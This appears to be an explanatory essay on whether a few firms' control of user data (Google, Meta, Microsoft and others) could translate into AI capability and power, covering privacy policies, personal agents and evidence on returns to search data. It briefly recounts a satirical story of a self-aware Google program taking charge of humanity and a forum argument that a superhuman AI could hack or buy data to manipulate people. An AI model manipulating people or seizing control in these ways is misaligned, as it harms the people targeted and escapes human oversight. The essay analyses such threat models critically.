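# Large firms' control of user data and the fear that it leads to AI power

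## The fear and the argument behind it

A few technology companies run the services that billions of people use to search, write to each other, store photographs, find their way and shop. *User data* is whatever people put into those services or leave behind in them, including messages, files, clicks, locations, purchases and conversations with chatbots. The same companies build artificial intelligence. Since the mid-2000s, some critics have feared that this combination will lead to something worse than lost privacy. They think the data will give a few firms the most capable AI, and that AI and data together will then give those firms power over the people the data describe, which in the extreme case nobody will be able to take back.

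Josh Woodward, a vice president at Google, is the kind of customer the critics have in mind. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) described standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing the tyre size of his family's Honda minivan. He asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which found the size, as any chatbot could have done. It then suggested one set of tyres for daily driving and another for all weathers, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos. When he needed his licence plate number at the counter, Gemini read it from a photograph. It also identified the van's exact trim by searching his Gmail.

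Woodward tells this harmless story to promote Personal Intelligence, a feature that stays off until the user turns it on. Gemini could already fetch things from a user's mail and photos, and Fortune (2026) reported that it can now reason across them. Woodward is open about the commercial advantage. He says the data "already lives at Google", so the user need not send it anywhere, and calls this "a key differentiator". Google launched the feature in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. By May, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), it was extending the version in its search engine to nearly 200 countries and territories, with no subscription required.

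The fear is that Google's assistant may become so much better than any rival's that someone like him cannot sensibly leave, especially once it is a *personal agent* that acts for him in his accounts. His corrections, along with everybody else's, may improve Google's models until no competitor can match them. A firm that knows his trips, his family and his habits may learn to steer what he buys, and later what he believes. If it can steer enough people at once, the usual ways of stopping a company may no longer work.

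### From a joke to a theory

Much of this was in print, as satire, twenty years ago. *Google Is God* (Taylor, 2006), a mock history of the future in the magazine *Business 2.0*, describes Google digitising every book, film and song, building "a complete database of human desire", and trying to predict what customers will need before they know it themselves. The problem is too hard for human brains, so the company writes a self-improving program called StrongBot. In January 2072 StrongBot becomes self-aware, copies itself onto chips around the planet and takes charge of human evolution for everyone's good. Some of the footnotes are real, including one that cites the historian George Dyson. A Google engineer had told Dyson in 2005 that the company was scanning books "to be read by an AI".

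By 2009, the joke comparing Google to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, was common enough to appear in Google's own search suggestions. *Google is Skynet, and other Internet conspiracies* (2009), in the Christian Science Monitor, invited readers to type "Google is" into the search box. The top suggestion was "Google is skynet", and the third was that Google was going to take over the world. The newspaper called the comparison silly. The suggestions show what many people typed, but they are weak evidence of what those people believed.

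In January 2014, Google paid $3.2 billion for Nest, which made thermostats and smoke alarms that sense when people are at home. Skynet jokes filled Twitter within fifteen minutes, according to Salon's *Google just moved into your house* (2014). Nest's founder, Tony Fadell, promised that its privacy policy limited the use of customer information to Nest's own products. When asked the same day whether that policy would ever change, he answered, "I'm not gonna say never." The Salon article expressed doubt that Nest's data would stay separate from the rest of Google's.

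Google then bought DeepMind, a British AI company of about fifty people, for a reported $400 to $500 million. In *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, Kopytoff (2014) explained that Google had people's search histories, locations and purchases, and DeepMind had algorithms that learn from large amounts of data. He raised modest dangers, such as software that wrongly infers a serious illness, or glasses that identify strangers in the street. The only DeepMind result he describes fits this logic poorly, because it is a program that learned seven Atari games from its own play, without any user data.

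Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School developed the unease into a theory in *Big other* (Zuboff, 2015), which uses the name *surveillance capitalism* for a form of capitalism that "aims to predict and modify human behavior" for revenue and control of markets. In her account, people leave traces when they use free services, and Google analyses the traces to predict which advertisements will succeed. Better predictions make its advertising auctions more lucrative, and the revenue motivates further collection. The firm then goes beyond prediction and intervenes in what users do, through continuous experiments. Zuboff argues that power once came from owning the means of production and now comes from "ownership of the means of behavioral modification".

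She adds a reason why the ordinary checks might fail. Industrial firms needed the public as workers and customers, which gave the public some power over them. Google's paying customers are advertisers, and it needs few workers. In 2014 the three largest Silicon Valley companies had revenues of $247 billion and 137,000 employees, while in 1990 the three largest Detroit carmakers had about the same revenues and 1.2 million employees. She calls the outcome a "coup des gens", a coup against people rather than the state.

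Zuboff's evidence is a close reading of two articles by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, and a long record of disputes over data collection, including a $7 million settlement after Google's Street View cars gathered data from private Wi-Fi networks. This is good evidence of how and why Google collected data, but it does not measure how much anyone's behaviour changed. Her theory does not require especially capable AI, since advertising prediction is enough to drive the loop. The power it describes has no central commander, and Zuboff explicitly distinguishes it from Big Brother. By 2022, in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, she was describing Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft as a political and economic order in their own right.

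The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the link to AI in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), which treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. This concentration was a handicap in the twentieth century because nobody could process so much information centrally, and Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. He argues that AI removes the handicap because "machine learning works better when the machine has more information to analyze". Whoever pools everything about a billion people will get much better algorithms than someone who respects privacy and holds partial records on a million. The old weakness of authoritarian regimes therefore "may become their decisive advantage". Harari's remedy is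 to keep "too much data from being concentrated in too few hands" (reprinted in Democracy Digest, *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*).

Harari's comparison is less helpful than it looks because it changes both the number of people and the completeness of their records. It also sets a billion people against a million, whereas a large firm's serious rivals may have a hundred million users, and the dispute is over whether the last nine hundred million matter much. His example, medical genetics, is a field where data about people is the subject of study. More information also helped AlphaZero, a Google program he describes earlier in the same essay, but the program generated that information. It taught itself chess in four hours by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from, and then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against a champion program.

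He also writes mainly about states, which can arrest people, while firms that hold data and algorithms cannot. In one of his cases, from 2017, a Palestinian labourer posted "Good morning" on Facebook in Arabic, and Facebook's translation software rendered it as "Hurt them". Israeli security forces arrested him and released him once they found the mistake.

For people who worry about the safety of advanced AI, the danger comes from the AI itself. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, a forum post, argues that a manipulator needs a good simulation of its target and that more data makes a better simulation. Phone numbers and email addresses let anyone with access join separate databases into one profile, and a superhuman AI could get that access by hacking or by buying it through shell companies. On this view, it hardly matters which firm collected the data or why. One commenter, who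 had spent several years targeting advertisements, replied that most people fall into groups, so software could manipulate someone who had guarded his data carefully by treating him like the many similar people who had not.

### Where user data enters a model

How data could make an AI more capable depends on how developers build it. A large language model, such as the one behind Gemini or ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Development has two main stages, and a further stage begins when someone uses the model.

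In *pretraining*, developers train the model on huge amounts of text, and often images and sound. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. The training data can include users' public posts, reviews and videos. It could also include private mail and files, if a firm chose to use them and the law and its own terms allowed it.

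*Post-training* shapes what the model does with that knowledge. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward it for answers that people rate highly, and set it tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must run. The most relevant material at this stage is *usage data*, the part of user data that records how people use an AI system: their prompts, their corrections, the outputs they accept or reject, and the traces of tasks the system carried out for them. The thumbs-down marks that Woodward asks users to give bad responses are an example of usage data.

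When someone then asks a question, the parameters normally do not change. The surrounding software gives the model the question along with other material, perhaps an email or a photograph, and the model uses all of it to answer. The email can make the answer much better without changing the parameters. If the firm does not save the exchange for training, later users do not benefit from it.

Google says, in Woodward's account, that Gemini does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library and only consults them to answer. Google does train on prompts and responses, after steps to filter out or obscure personal data. This is the company's description of its own practice, and the word "directly" matters because a response may repeat what Gemini found in a user's email. The reply that gave Woodward his licence plate number was such a response, and only the filtering would keep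 that number out of the training data.

If the account is right, mail and photographs consulted when the product is used produce *within-user learning*, in which one person's data improves the product for that person. Prompts and ratings used in training produce *across-user learning*, in which some people's data improves the product for everyone. The private mail and family photographs that alarm people most would then mainly give Woodward a reason to stay with Google, while his prompts and ratings would be more likely to lead to a better model.

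### A resource that use does not exhaust

Data is *non-rival*, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for the next. In this respect it differs from oil, to which people often compare it, because burning a barrel of oil uses it up. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) contrasts a kilogram of rice, which feeds somebody once, with a million labelled images, which any number of firms can use to train algorithms at the same time. Similarly, a firm's holding Woodward's photographs does not by itself stop anyone else from having copies.

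A firm can still refuse to share its own data. Jones and Tonetti think large datasets may be easier to keep from others than ideas are, because a firm can encrypt and monitor a database, while engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs. They point out that machine learning methods are public, but each maker of self-driving cars keeps its driving data private. A firm may hoard data even where sharing would benefit society, because it fears that a newcomer will use the data to displace it.

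Their simplest model also shows what a feedback loop amounts to. Suppose several firms run self-driving cars. A firm's output $Y$ depends on its workforce $\nu$ and its data $D$, and the number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much data matters:

$$Y = D^{\eta}\,\nu$$

Every mile driven yields one piece of data, so data grows with output: $D = A\,Y$. The factor $A$ stands for how much usable data the firm gets for each unit it produces, and it is larger if the firm may also learn from other firms' cars. Putting the second equation into the first and solving for output gives

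$$Y = \left(A^{\eta}\,\nu\right)^{1/(1-\eta)}$$

The exponent $1/(1-\eta)$ is greater than one because more output brings more data, which in turn brings more output. The strength of this loop depends on $\eta$. Ten times as much usable data per unit of output raises output by about 29 per cent if $\eta$ is 0.1, and tenfold if $\eta$ is 0.5. (Both values of $\eta$ are illustrations, not estimates.) A loop can therefore be real and still too weak to matter much. The model also treats all firms as equal in size, so it does not show one firm gaining a lead over the others. Showing that would take further assumptions about which firms start with more data and which can get access to it.

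### The argument in six premises

None of these writers sets out every step from a store of user data to a firm that nobody can remove, so the argument below combines parts of their work.

1. **A few firms hold, and can combine, much of the world's user data.** The combining is *data consolidation*: one firm joins a person's data from several services and devices, as Google did with Woodward's mail and photographs.
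2. **A feedback loop and switching costs keep the data flowing to them.** In a *data feedback loop* more users give more data, which improves the product, which attracts more users. A *switching cost* is what a user loses in money, effort or stored history by moving to a rival.
3. **The data gives them more capable AI.** It must give them better models than rivals can build without it, and in the strong version it keeps them in possession of the best *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.
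4. **Knowledge of people, joined to capable AI, gives power over those people.** Predicting what somebody will do is not yet power over them. The firm must be able to change what they do, and in ways that matter to it.
5. **Rivals, users and law do not undo the lead.** Competitors might find other data or do without it, users might leave, and governments might force firms to share data or forbid them to combine it.
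6. **The resulting power suffices for takeover.** A *takeover* means that one person or group gains control over a state or the world which others can no longer remove, even with armies, courts and elections at their disposal.

Zuboff argues at length for the first, second, fourth and fifth premises. Jones and Tonetti state the loop in the second precisely. Harari contributes mostly to the third and fourth. The sixth has the least support when applied to firms, because Harari's dictators already control a state before they collect the data, and the distributed power Zuboff describes has no leader who could take over a state.

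### Three conclusions that people run together

The most modest conclusion is that large firms will dominate their markets. It requires premises 1, 2 and 5: the firms have the data, the data keeps customers with them, and nothing dislodges them. It doesn't require premise 3, because a search engine or an email service can be very hard to leave even if its owner doesn't have the best AI model. Zuboff's advertising loop would also produce this dominance even if AI research stopped.

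Premises 1 and 3 together are enough to give a firm a lead in AI capability today, but the lead lasts only if premises 2 and 5 also hold. Both conclusions depend on premise 3, which evidence about market share cannot establish. A firm might have 90 per cent of a market and learn little from its users that a rival could not get from public text, hired experts or programs that practise on their own, as AlphaZero did. A firm with few consumers might also build the best model in the world.

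The usual argument for takeover needs all six premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all six together only about a one in four chance. In a shorter version without premise 3, the firm's AI is no better than its rivals', but its knowledge of people is unmatched. Premises 4 and 6 are then harder to defend, because all of the firm's power must come from knowing people better.

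## What the firms hold and what they may use

The first premise is that a few firms hold, and can combine, much of the world's user data. It is hard to dispute that they hold it. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026), by Courtney Radsch, counts 15 Google services with more than 500 million users each, including YouTube, where people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Her earlier essay, *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it's too Late* (2024), also lists specialised records. Google has the data of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, and Amazon gained access to health data when it bought One Medical, a chain of clinics.

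A firm can keep a photograph for fifteen years without learning anything from it. People who fear that control of user data leads to AI power conflate four things: storing data, being able to read it, being allowed to use it for a given purpose, and actually training a model on it.

### From storage to training

A firm can store data on its machines without being able to read it, if the data is encrypted and the firm doesn't have the key. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the devices of the people in a conversation have the key, so the firm that carries their messages cannot read them. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, works this way, so Meta can see who writes to whom and when, but not what they write. Processing data on the user's device can also keep it from the firm. For example, a phone that sorts its owner's photographs itself need not send them anywhere.

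Encryption can stop the company that carries a message from reading it, but a user who asks an AI assistant to answer a friend's message gives the assistant the text. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, in its October 2026 version, says that Google does not end-to-end encrypt the messages people write and send with Gemini. Meta plans a partial solution for Muse, the personal agent it launched in September 2026. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer inside a data centre, which also holds the user's data. Later in the year, Meta (2026) plans to offer a version encrypted with a key that only the user has, "so not even Meta can access it". That wording suggests that Meta could access the present version if it chose to.

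A firm may not be allowed to use all the data it can read. Its terms of service, its contracts and the law limit what it may do with the data, and these limits often differ for individual users and businesses. When the firm chooses what to train on, it may also leave out data it is allowed to use because the data is repetitive, risky or not worth cleaning.

### What the policies allow

The best comparison of the rules for consumers is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford study by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025). They read 28 policy documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and hand-coded what each one discloses. They concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training, so the finding rests on a notice inside its Nova chatbot.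 Anthropic used to train on chats only if users agreed, but in the autumn of 2025 it switched to training unless they object.

Only Microsoft said it strips names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details from chats before training. Anthropic keeps chats for thirty days if the user has refused training and for five years otherwise. Google said it would train on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, Microsoft excluded users under 18, and Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not address the question. People also read some of the chats. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing conversations for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user from what the workers shared.

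A policy often says only that a firm "may" do something, which reserves the right but does not show that the firm does it. The Stanford team assumes that firms train on data wherever the policy does not rule it out. That is a fair assumption for chats but a weaker one for other material. The study includes voice data in what Google may train on, but Google's current notice says that it does not use recordings from Gemini's voice mode to improve its services unless the user opts in, though it does use transcripts by default.

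Most of the last column in the table below comes from the Stanford study, with newer information from Google and Meta. The table also includes Apple and SpaceX/xAI (the combined business behind the social network X and the chatbot Grok), which the study did not cover. Most of the user numbers are rough orders of magnitude, and Apple's is a count of devices.

| Firm | Main services and devices | Kinds of user data | Users | Does consumer data train models by default? |
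|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search, Gmail, Photos, Maps, YouTube, Android, Gemini | Searches, mail, photos, location, viewing, chats | Billions | Chats: yes, while a setting called Keep activity is on. Mail and photos: only through what an assistant draws from them |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, AI glasses, Muse | Posts, photos, contacts, chats | Billions | Chats, posts and photos: yes. Private messages: no |
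| Microsoft | Windows, Office, Bing, LinkedIn, GitHub, Copilot | Documents, searches, careers, code, chats | Over a billion | Chats and data from Bing, MSN and advertisements: yes. Uploaded files: no |
| Apple | iPhone, Mac, iCloud, Siri | Messages, photos, location, health | Over two billion devices | No, according to Apple |
| Amazon | Online shop, Alexa, One Medical, Nova | Purchases, voice requests, health, chats | Hundreds of millions | Policies silent; a notice in Nova says it may |
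| OpenAI | ChatGPT, dots | Chats, uploaded files | 700 million (August 2025) | Yes, with an opt-out |
| Anthropic | Claude, Duet | Chats, uploaded files | Well below ChatGPT's | Yes, with an opt-out |
| SpaceX/xAI | X, Grok, Grok Bot | Posts, chats | Hundreds of millions | X has shared its users' data to train Grok |

Holding the most user data does not by itself put a firm ahead in training data. Nearly all the firms train on usage data from their AI products, and OpenAI probably had the most of it in 2025, when ChatGPT had over half of the American chatbot market. Google, Meta and Microsoft have policies that also allow training on data from their other products, which for Meta means posts, photos and captions. Apple holds some of the most intimate user data but says that it does not train its models on customers' private data or interactions.

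### One email and one company file

Suppose a hotel in Chicago confirms a booking by writing to somebody's private Gmail account.

1. **The email arrives.** Google stores it, and its software can read the text. Otherwise Gmail could not search the message or check it for spam.
2. **The owner does nothing further.** The commitments in Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* apply. Google does not use the email to target advertisements. Without permission, it does not use it to train models outside Workspace, the family of products that includes Gmail and Docs. If the owner reports the message as spam, Google may use the report, anonymised or pooled with others, to improve the spam filter.
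3. **The owner asks Gemini, inside Gmail, to summarise it.** The model reads the email in order to answer. Google says it does not train Gemini or other generative models on the content.
4. **The owner connects Gmail to Google Search and asks for restaurants near the hotel.** The question goes to AI Mode, the part of Search that works like a chatbot. AI Mode finds the booking, summarises it and suggests some restaurants. Google trains its models on such summaries, excerpts and inferences, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. If an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file".
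5. **The owner disconnects Gmail and deletes the email.** What AI Mode drew from it remains in the Search history, and Google may go on training on it until the owner deletes that as well.

Some whole emails can therefore end up in training data, even though, as Woodward said of Gemini, Google does not train directly on the inbox. Google's documentation for the Gemini app, quoted by PC Gamer, has similar wording about summaries and excerpts. Still, an inbox of twenty thousand emails would reach training only a few messages at a time, depending on what its owner asked.

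However, this consent is less free than it looks. Users can stop Google from training on their future Gemini chats by turning off Keep activity, but then Gemini can't connect to Gmail or the rest of Workspace. Anyone who wants to connect Gemini to their mail must therefore let Google train on their chats. Google could separate the two, since it already does so for Gemini inside Gmail.

Google stores a company's price list in Google Drive and its software can read it, as with the email, but business terms limit what Google may do with it. In April 2026 Google introduced Workspace Intelligence, which draws on a business customer's Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat to answer employees' questions. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026), employees get answers only from content they already have permission to view. The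 data is therefore combined within one company. Google says that, unless the customer permits it, people do not review the content and Google does not use it to train generative models outside the customer's domain. The contract terms for Google's cloud AI services contain a similar commitment.

The protection depends on which account an employee uses. If an employee uploads the same price list to Gemini from a personal account with Keep activity on, the consumer rules apply and Google may train on it. King and colleagues found the same split elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI, for instance, does not train on organisations' data unless they opt in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get by default the privacy that consumers must ask for.

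This matters for the first premise because a large part of the world's most valuable information is in business accounts. Under terms like these, a firm that hosts the files of a bank, a hospital and a car maker can't train its next model on them. To do so, it would have to break its contracts in secret or get customers to sign different ones.

### The data comes together

Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* says the company doesn't use personal data in Google Photos to train generative models outside that product, and never uses it for advertisements. The page adds that other policies may apply when users take their data to other services, as Personal Intelligence invites them to do. When users connect Gmail or Photos to AI Mode, that one choice opens records that had been separate for years to all of Google's Search services, including Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels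 and Translate.

*Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* (Silva, 2026) reports that AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users. That figure counts everyone who uses AI Mode, including people whom Google put there by default, so it doesn't show how many have chosen to link their mail. Even without the link, AI Mode gathers more than the old search box did. Its average query is three times as long, and in the United States more than one in six queries include something besides text, such as voice or an image. People also increasingly use it to plan and to ask for ideas, which tells Google more about what they intend to do.

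Apple's deal with Google shows that two large firms can work together on AI without pooling their users' data. In January 2026, they announced that the next generation of Apple's models, including those behind a more personal Siri, would be based on Gemini. Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that its own staff cannot read what people send there. Under those terms, Google supplies the technology but does not see people's requests to Siri or the messages and photographs that Siri uses, so it cannot learn from Apple's users as it learns from its own. The deal extends Google's reach as a supplier while Apple keeps control of the data.

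### What the agents ask for

Personal agents increase consolidation more than assistants that only answer questions. Max von Thun names six such agents in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*: Google's Gemini Spark, Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet, SpaceX's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Copilot. Von Thun works for the Open Markets Institute and is arguing for a position. But the products do need wide access to users' accounts, because an agent cannot book a trip without a calendar, a mailbox and some way to pay.

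Google's agent, Gemini Spark, is the best documented. When it reached Australia in July 2026, Google advertised in *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) that it connects to Gmail, Docs and Sheets with "zero setup required" and keeps working while the user's phone is locked. Google has since renamed it Tasks. According to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, it can connect to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, YouTube and Maps, among others, and to more than fifty outside services such as OpenTable and Instacart. The connections are off until the user turns them on. Tasks is free for adults in six countries, including the United States, India and Japan.

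The agent can also collect information as it works. To act on websites, Gemini may use a remote browser, run by Google, that handles page content and the cookies that keep the user logged in. On some Android phones, it can operate other companies' apps, taking screenshots as it does so. When the Keep activity setting is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. Google may therefore learn what a person does inside a rival's app without buying the rival or making an agreement with it, because the user logs in and lets Gemini operate the app.

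Muse requests much the same range of access. Users choose which apps it connects to and whether it may send email or only read it. It can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate and pay, and it can turn a recipe saved on Instagram into a shopping list. Meta has built in some real restraints. Muse uses passwords without seeing them, a second agent must approve anything it sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Meta says that conversations and data on the virtual machine do not go to its advertising systems. It trains its models on users' interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Von Thun is not reassured, and reports that Meta's former security chief called Muse an "insane" privacy risk.

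Copilot is at home in Office, where many people's documents already are. At the time of the Stanford study it also remembered details such as a user's name, interests and goals from one conversation to the next, unless the user turned that off. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a weaker position, since neither runs a mail service on the scale of Gmail. For dots or Duet to work through a user's mail, the user must link an account at another company, and that company must let the agent in. SpaceX has X, with its posts and private messages, but needs the same cooperation for most people's email. Von Thun says that the giants are already restricting rivals' access to their platforms. (What an agent's growing store of memories does to a user's freedom to leave is a separate matter.)

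### Stocks and flows

Radsch thinks critics and regulators have paid too much attention to how much data each firm owns. She sorts the data that goes into generative AI into four kinds:

- **First-party data** comes from a firm's own services, such as search queries, posts, usage logs and the videos people upload.
- **Licensed data** comes from other owners under contract, such as publishers and Reddit, a large discussion site.
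- **Scraped data** comes from the open web, whether or not its authors agreed.
- **Synthetic data** is output that AI models produce and developers then use to train models.

She claims that power lies less in owning a stock of any of these than in deciding who may get data, on what conditions and for what purpose. Her best example is Google's treatment of websites. Google copies web pages for its search engine with a program called a crawler, and it also uses the copies for AI features. A newspaper that keeps its articles out of those features risks disappearing from search results, where Google's share is more than 85 per cent in many countries. Google doesn't own the articles, but publishers let it use them because refusing would put too many of their readers at risk.

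Firms can also use their control of data to keep others out. Google trains models on YouTube videos, but has told other companies that their doing so would violate YouTube's terms of service. X has also restricted others from using its posts to train AI. Companies other than the AI giants can limit access too. Cloudflare, which routes about a fifth of the world's web traffic, has begun to block AI crawlers by default on behalf of the sites it serves.

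Radsch expects synthetic data to reinforce these advantages, because good synthetic data requires a good model, and good models have so far required large amounts of the other three kinds. In a footnote, she excludes simulations and synthetic mathematics from her argument because they may affect competition differently. This exception is large and includes AlphaZero's games against itself.

On the flow argument, Microsoft or Google may hold no more of a user's data than they did five years ago and still have more power over the user's life, if their agents can enter every account and rival agents cannot. An inventory of holdings would not show this change. The argument is harder to test, however, than a claim about how much data firms hold. Radsch gives examples of firms that set terms for others, but doesn't measure how much their models improved as a result.

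### Several firms often have the same data

Economists who doubt the premise seldom deny that the firms hold huge stores of data. Abbott and Marar, whom Radsch cites, argue that not all proprietary data is unique or irreplaceable and that developers can often substitute one source for another. For example, a guest's Gmail account, the hotel, a booking site and the bank that issued the card may all have a record of the same hotel booking. If the guest asked ChatGPT to plan the trip, OpenAI has some of the details too.

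Radsch's own review of licensing deals partly supports the doubters. She found that exclusive contracts between data owners and AI developers are "extraordinarily rare". Reddit, by her account, made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI. Publishers' archives and languages with little presence online also hold plenty of material that nobody has yet turned into data. She concedes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while it stays non-exclusive, but argues that firms can tie data to other things without an exclusivity clause, for instance by offering a publisher credits for their cloud services. After its deal with Google, Reddit also blocked other search engines' crawlers, so for a time only Google could show new Reddit discussions.

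Substituting one set of data for another works better for some purposes than for others. A developer training a model on how families plan holidays can use data from any large group of families, and several firms have such data, though how much it improves a model, if at all, is a separate question. But an assistant needs Woodward's own photographs to tell him his licence plate number. He can export them from Google to a rival, but until he does, the rival's assistant has to ask him for the number.

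## How much more data improves a service: the evidence from search

A large store of user data gives a firm an advantage only if the data improves the product, and a better product brings in more data only if people notice and switch to it. The second premise depends on both assumptions. Web search is the best place to test them because search engines log huge numbers of queries and clicks, people keep searching for the same things, and three companies have let outside researchers measure how data affects their results.

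In search, the data feedback loop works through across-user learning from clicks. If thousands of people type the same query, skip the first two results and click on the third, the engine moves that page to the top, so the next person finds it sooner. If the results become noticeably better, some people switch from a rival engine, and their clicks improve the results again.

The strength of the loop depends on returns to data and the demand response. *Returns to data* measure how much a product improves with more data, and they are diminishing if each addition helps less than the last. The *demand response* measures how many people switch products when one improves. A search engine could have high returns to data and still gain few users, because hardly anyone compares search engines.

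### When a loop tips a market

Suppose a search engine wins 100 users from its rival for some unrelated reason, such as a good advertisement. Their clicks improve its results, and the improvement brings in $100g$ further users, where $g$ combines the returns to data with the demand response. Those users click on things too, which brings in another $100g^2$, and so on:

$$100\,(1+g+g^2+\dots)=\frac{100}{1-g}$$

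The engine ends up with 200 new users if $g$ is 0.5 and 101 if $g$ is 0.01. If $g$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the engine grows until there is nobody left to win over, which economists call *tipping*.

In this sum, improvement is automatic, but firms have to invest in it, and data may change how much they want to invest. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) summarises a model of this by Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021). Jens Prüfer is an author of both papers. In the model, a market is *data-driven* if a firm's marginal cost of innovation, meaning the cost of making the product a little better, falls as the firm gets more information from its users.

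If a small firm with better technology than the leader spends heavily to launch a better search engine and starts to win users, the leader can match the improvement for less money because it has far more data. It regains its lead before the small firm has earned back what it spent. Investors who expect this will not fund the small firm. The leader knows they won't, so it has little reason to improve its own product. The market ends up with one dominant firm and little innovation.

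The argument holds only if the leader can copy quickly and its data is what makes copying cheap. It would not apply to a newcomer with an advantage that the leader cannot reproduce from its logs. Whether real markets meet these conditions is an empirical question, and this section starts with how much data improves search results.

### What Bing's logs show

Google and Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing, have each taken a position on search data that suits their own business. Google's Hal Varian argued in 2015 that returns to data in search diminish quickly, so a larger store of clicks adds little to the quality of the results. Microsoft told the European Commission that acquiring enough data would be "a significant barrier to entry".

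Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal logs to test how much additional data improves search results. They sampled 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in the logs for a year and followed each for the next twelve months, until January 2023. They measured quality by the *click-through rate*, here the share of searches in which the user clicks on the top result.

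Allcott and colleagues estimated how often people click on each page that reaches the top of Bing's list, and then how this estimate rises as Bing accumulates searches for the query. They used only the changes in clicks that came with a new top page, because a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. People who search for a news event on the first day may click more eagerly than people who look it up later to check a date, so clicks can fall for reasons unrelated to the engine.

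They fitted the results to a formula in which $r$ is the click-through rate and $n$ is the number of earlier searches for the same query:

$$r=\alpha+\beta\,\frac{n^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

The number $\theta$ sets the shape of the curve. If $\theta$ is 0, every search helps as much as the one before. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the formula turns into $r=\alpha+\beta\ln n$, a logarithm. They estimated $\theta$ at 0.946 and $\beta$ at 0.0056, so the curve is very nearly logarithmic. On a logarithmic curve each doubling of the data adds the same amount, whatever the starting point, but each doubling takes twice as many searches as the last. Putting their estimates into the formula gives these gains for a single query:

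| Earlier searches for the query | Gain in click-through rate (percentage points) | Average gain per extra search |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| From 10 to 100 | 1.6 | 0.017 |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.0002 |

A new search engine gains its first 1.4 points from nine searches, while an engine that has already seen a query 1,000 times needs 9,000 more searches to gain 2 points.

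The same curve applies to whole search engines. Allcott and colleagues predict that with Google's data Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. They take Google to be 4.28 times Bing's size, which is about 2.1 doublings. Before rounding, the gain is 1.29 points, so

$$\frac{1.29}{\log_2 4.28}\approx 0.6\ \text{points per doubling}$$

The ratio of 4.28 may be too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Google has 88.9 per cent of American desktop searches and Bing has the rest, which makes Google eight times as large as Bing. That is three doublings, so the gain would be about 1.9 points, which is still small.

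The gain from another billion searches, spread over queries in the usual proportions, depends on how many an engine has already had. An engine that has had a billion doubles its data and gains 0.6 of a point. One that has had a hundred billion increases its data by 1 per cent and gains less than a hundredth of a point.

Bing would gain more from 1,000 extra searches for every query than from all of Google's data. The extra searches would raise its click-through rate to 25.0 per cent, and most of the improvement would come from rare queries, for which Bing has the least data. But Google can't supply 1,000 searches for a query that hardly anyone makes. At a ratio of 4.28 Google searches to each Bing search, if Bing has received a query three times, Google has received it about thirteen times.

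Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work "more speculative than the rest of our findings". They assume that extra searches affect clicks only by changing the results and their order. They use only new queries, few of which become very popular, so they have to extrapolate to common queries. They also leave out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more users. But older estimates are similar. In a study by He and colleagues, going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 points, compared with the 1.5 implied by the Bing curve. Schaefer and Sapi, using data from Yahoo, found a rise of 3 to 5 points for going from 1 search to 5,000, compared with 6.1 on the Bing curve.

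The team discloses ties to both Microsoft and Google. Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and Leon Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the logs. Matthew Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and has belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. The result is more convenient for Google than for Microsoft, which presumably wants Google's data.

### Whether better results win users

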